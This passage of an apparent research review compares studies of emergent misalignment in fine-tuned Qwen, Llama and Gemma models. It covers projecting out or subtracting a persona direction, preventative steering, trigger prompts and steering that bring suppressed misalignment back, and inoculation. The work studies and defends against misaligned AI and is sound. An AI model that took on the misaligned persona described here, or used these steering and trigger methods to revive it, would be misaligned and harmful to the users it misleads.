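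The first edit was meant to separate being a bad character from being able to portray one, which a novelist might want the model to do. Nadaf found a direction for each, removed the portrayal direction from the other, and projected out the remainder. This lowered the misalignment gap by 0.23 and the corresponding gap for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The uncertainty is too large to say that the edit reduced portrayal more than misalignment, but it clearly didn't affect only the disposition to be bad.

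The second edit subtracted the persona part of the LoRA update from three misaligned models. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment gap by about 30, and the edit lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.15. The persona part made up 0.3% of the weight change. The edit covered up to 12 directions out of 5,120, and 12 random directions would contain about 0.23% of the change. The subtraction therefore removed little more than a random one would have, so its failure is almost no evidence about what a better-aimed subtraction could do.

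The third edit projected the persona out of six output matrices in the original model, two at each of the three layers. Nadaf then tested whether the persona was actually gone.

### A test that brings the behavior back

Retraining can expose a suppressed behavior, as in the experiment that restored a robot's drawer-opening skill, but the retraining may itself teach the behavior again. Nadaf's test avoids this problem by adding the persona direction to the activations at increasing strengths, without any training. If an edit has removed the disposition, bringing it back should require adding the direction at a higher strength, and each further increase should have a smaller effect.

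| Model and direction added | Strength at which misalignment appeared | Rise in the gap per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, persona direction | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited model, persona direction | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited model, persona direction measured again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited model, random direction | Not reached | 1.1 |

The edited model needed exactly the same strength and responded slightly more. When Nadaf searched the edited model for persona directions again, about 97% of what turned up lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

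The test is a good idea, but this edit had little chance of passing it. The edit changes only the output of six matrices, while the test adds the persona direction directly to the activations, where later layers process it as before. Nadaf also left 90 of Qwen2.5-14B's 96 such matrices (two in each of 48 layers) unedited. These can still write along the persona directions, which probably explains why the second search found those directions again. The edited model had also never been misaligned, so the test shows that the capacity for misalignment remained, but not whether the edit would realign a misaligned model.

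Nadaf limits the conclusion to edits of this kind. A different set of weight directions, where the changes in three misaligned models were concentrated, looked more promising. Nadaf blocked these directions during fine-tuning but didn't test removing them from a finished model. Blocking them reduced the share of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and it reduced the ability to portray bad characters by more than half.

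#### Does a trigger prompt bring it back?

Particular wording in a prompt can also bring a disposition back. Nadaf gave the edited model a prompt that made bad behavior seem expected, and the misalignment gap rose. Nadaf reports in the main text that the rise crossed the threshold for a return of misalignment, but in the appendix that it fell short. The evidence is weak either way, because it consists of a single measurement and includes no generated answers.

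Better evidence comes from a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, which Nadaf also describes. They found that after any of three common methods for reducing emergent misalignment, contextual triggers, including some harmless prompts, could still bring it out. Misalignment fell even when the trigger was present, but tests without triggers overstated how well the methods worked.

### When subtraction makes misalignment worse

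Instead of using projection, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) subtracted a fixed persona vector from the activations while fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*). They fine-tuned all the weights and switched the subtraction off before testing. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Persona vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
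|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Subtracting the persona made the models more misaligned in all six runs, while subtracting a random vector reduced misalignment. Nadaf gives the increase in the 7B model as 24% to 51%, which matches only the first run.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the optimizer compensates for the subtraction. Suppose that the training data is easiest to predict when the later layers receive a persona value of 3, and that the original model supplies 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the value to 3. If the developer subtracts 4 at every training step, the model has to supply 7 for the later layers to receive 3. When the developer stops subtracting, the later layers receive 7.

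| During training | What later layers receive if the model supplies $p$ | What the model learns to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $p$ | 3 |
| Subtract 4 | $p - 4$ | 7 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Add 4 | $p + 4$ | −1 |

Projection behaves differently because the later layers receive 0 whatever value of $p$ the model supplies. Changing $p$ can't improve the predictions, so training doesn't push $p$ in either direction. Unlike the model in this example, a real model can also learn the task through other directions.

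The approach suggested in the last row is to add the unwanted vector during training, rather than subtract it, and then remove it afterward. Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it preventative steering. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the added vector already supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to learn it. Preventative steering resembles SKU, in which engineers strengthen harmful behavior in a copy of the model before subtracting it.

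Drake and Eberstadt added a persona vector during training only when fine-tuning the 7B and 32B models on insecure code. Full fine-tuning on this data causes hardly any misalignment, and the 32B model's rate was 0.50% both with and without the vector. They take this as evidence that pushing a model along the persona direction during training can't make it misaligned. But if their explanation of the medical result is right, adding the vector should reduce misalignment, and a reduction from 0.50% would be very hard to detect.

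### Is it the operation or the data?

Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment by using projection during training. They fine-tuned the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA, which does cause misalignment. Over three runs, the misalignment rate averaged 5.1% without projection, 1.2% with the persona direction projected out, and 5.0% with a random direction projected out. The model still learned to write insecure code. In the first run, 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure with the persona direction projected out, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. This is better evidence of a useful intervention than Nadaf's zero, because projection reduced the broad misalignment while preserving most of the narrow behavior the model was trained on.

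They attribute the different results to the data. Insecure code contains no stated harmful intent, and a LoRA adapter can change the model only in limited ways, so adopting a malicious persona may be an easy shortcut to writing such code. Blocking the shortcut forces the model to learn to write insecure code without the persona. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so the persona is part of what the model is learning, and training keeps pushing the model toward it.

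Some of their measurements fit this account. Before fine-tuning, steering the model toward the persona made insecure code easier to predict, while steering in a random direction had almost no effect. But steering toward the persona also made secure code easier to predict, about 70% as much. After full fine-tuning, the persona's effect on the training loss was almost zero for insecure code and larger for three kinds of openly harmful advice. The order of the four datasets by this effect matched their order by misalignment rate, but with four points and one run each, this could easily be a coincidence.

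Nadaf thinks the operation matters instead, and argues that Drake and Eberstadt got opposite results from steering and projection with the same data and the same kind of fine-tuning. This misreads their experiment. The figures Nadaf cites, a fall from 21.4% to 9.8% on bad medical advice, come from projecting the persona out of the model after training. During training, Drake and Eberstadt used projection only with LoRA on insecure code and subtracted the persona vector only in full fine-tuning on medical advice, so the operation, the data and the training method all changed together.

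| Model | Operation | When | Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (Nadaf) | Projection | During training | LoRA, financial advice | 27.7% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Nadaf) | Projection | Afterward | LoRA | 27.9% → 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | Projection | During training | LoRA, insecure code | 5.1% → 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | Projection | Afterward | Full, medical advice | 21.4% → 9.8% |
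| Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | Fixed subtraction | During training | Full, medical advice | 19.2% → 28.4% |

Nadaf's main experiment is a better argument. Risky financial advice is openly harmful, and projection still prevented misalignment, so openly harmful data alone doesn't make removing a persona backfire. But that experiment used LoRA. The missing test is projection during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. If the result depends on the operation, misalignment should fall in that test. If Drake and Eberstadt are right about the data, it should stay the same or rise.

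Softer versions of projection have worked less well. Nadaf describes two methods that add a penalty to the training loss when the model moves along unwanted directions or activates unwanted features. With one, the model learned to represent the trait in other directions, and with the other, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Nadaf's model trained with projection stayed aligned through a second pass, possibly because projection makes a direction useless to the model, while a penalty only discourages its use.

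### Directions that cause misalignment but don't remove it

Adding Nadaf's persona direction to the original model could make almost half of its answers misaligned, but projecting the persona subspace out of a misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found a larger difference between the effects of adding and removing a direction. They built a second persona vector from prompts that asked the 32B model to be evil or ethical, without using any misaligned fine-tuned model. Adding this vector to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to 11.5%. Removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice did not lower the misalignment rate, which was 21.0% before and 27.3% after. Removing the direction measured from that model's own misaligned answers cut the rate to 10.1%.

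Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, saw the same thing with single features from sparse autoencoders. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. This made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, which the researchers labeled "megalomaniacal declarations", cut the share of misaligned answers to about 1% in all three fields. But subtracting the features that best caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't reliably reduce it.

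Adding a direction has to trigger only one mechanism that produces misaligned answers, while subtraction has to disable every such mechanism the fine-tuned model uses. A direction that did not cause a particular model's misalignment can still cause misalignment when added.

It also matters whether different kinds of harmful training strengthen the same persona. Nadaf found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap. Their directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after they adjusted for dimensions in which activations always vary a lot. Removing the direction they found for insecure code didn't reduce the misalignment caused by medical advice. The two studies measured different things, since Nadaf compared overall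 shifts in activations and Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned answers with aligned ones. Drake and Eberstadt's result is the more practical warning for developers because they tested whether removing a direction reduced the behavior.

Vetter and colleagues' best results look more encouraging than the 36% reduction in Nadaf's model, or the selective steering that left more than half of a Llama model's misaligned answers in place, but they probably overstate the effect somewhat. The researchers selected about 30 candidate features per model and tried several strengths, so the lowest rates of misaligned answers are the best of many attempts. Each test used eight questions with 30 answers each, and each model had a single training run.

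### Did anything simpler work?

In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, inoculation prevented misalignment better than projection did. Inoculation adds a note to each training prompt that explains the bad behavior. Here, the note presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise, which made the code weaker evidence of a malicious writer. None of the model's 800 answers were misaligned in any of the three runs, compared with 6 to 13 per run with projection. The model's code also became more coherent.

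Changing the training data can also help. Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues, who developed a form of projection during fine-tuning in 2025, got the same benefit from including 100 harmless answers. For models that are already misaligned, Askin and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on good answers from almost any topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. This may also suppress misalignment rather than remove it, and according to Nadaf, OpenAI researchers who studied such repairs described them as suppression.

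### How many models and runs?

Nadaf's results all come from one model. The main projection experiment had three training runs, but the random comparison used the same random subspace in all three, and most follow-up tests had a single run. Drake and Eberstadt repeated their main results three times, but only with Qwen2.5 models. The projection results do have support from another model family, since Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues' method cut misalignment from insecure code about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, as well as about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

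Emergent misalignment is inconsistent across models. Nadaf cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in every run, mostly at the largest sizes. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests with LoRA and insecure code, the 32B model became misaligned in four of five runs, while misalignment in the 7B and 14B versions stayed at or below about 2%. Researchers can't learn much about an intervention by testing it on a model that would have stayed aligned anyway, and results from small models may not carry over to models where the problem is worse.

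The OpenAI researchers found a persona feature in GPT-4o, a much larger model, and steering that feature raised or lowered misalignment. This supports the idea of an underlying persona, but they steered the model after it had finished training, so the result doesn't show whether projection during fine-tuning would work at that size.
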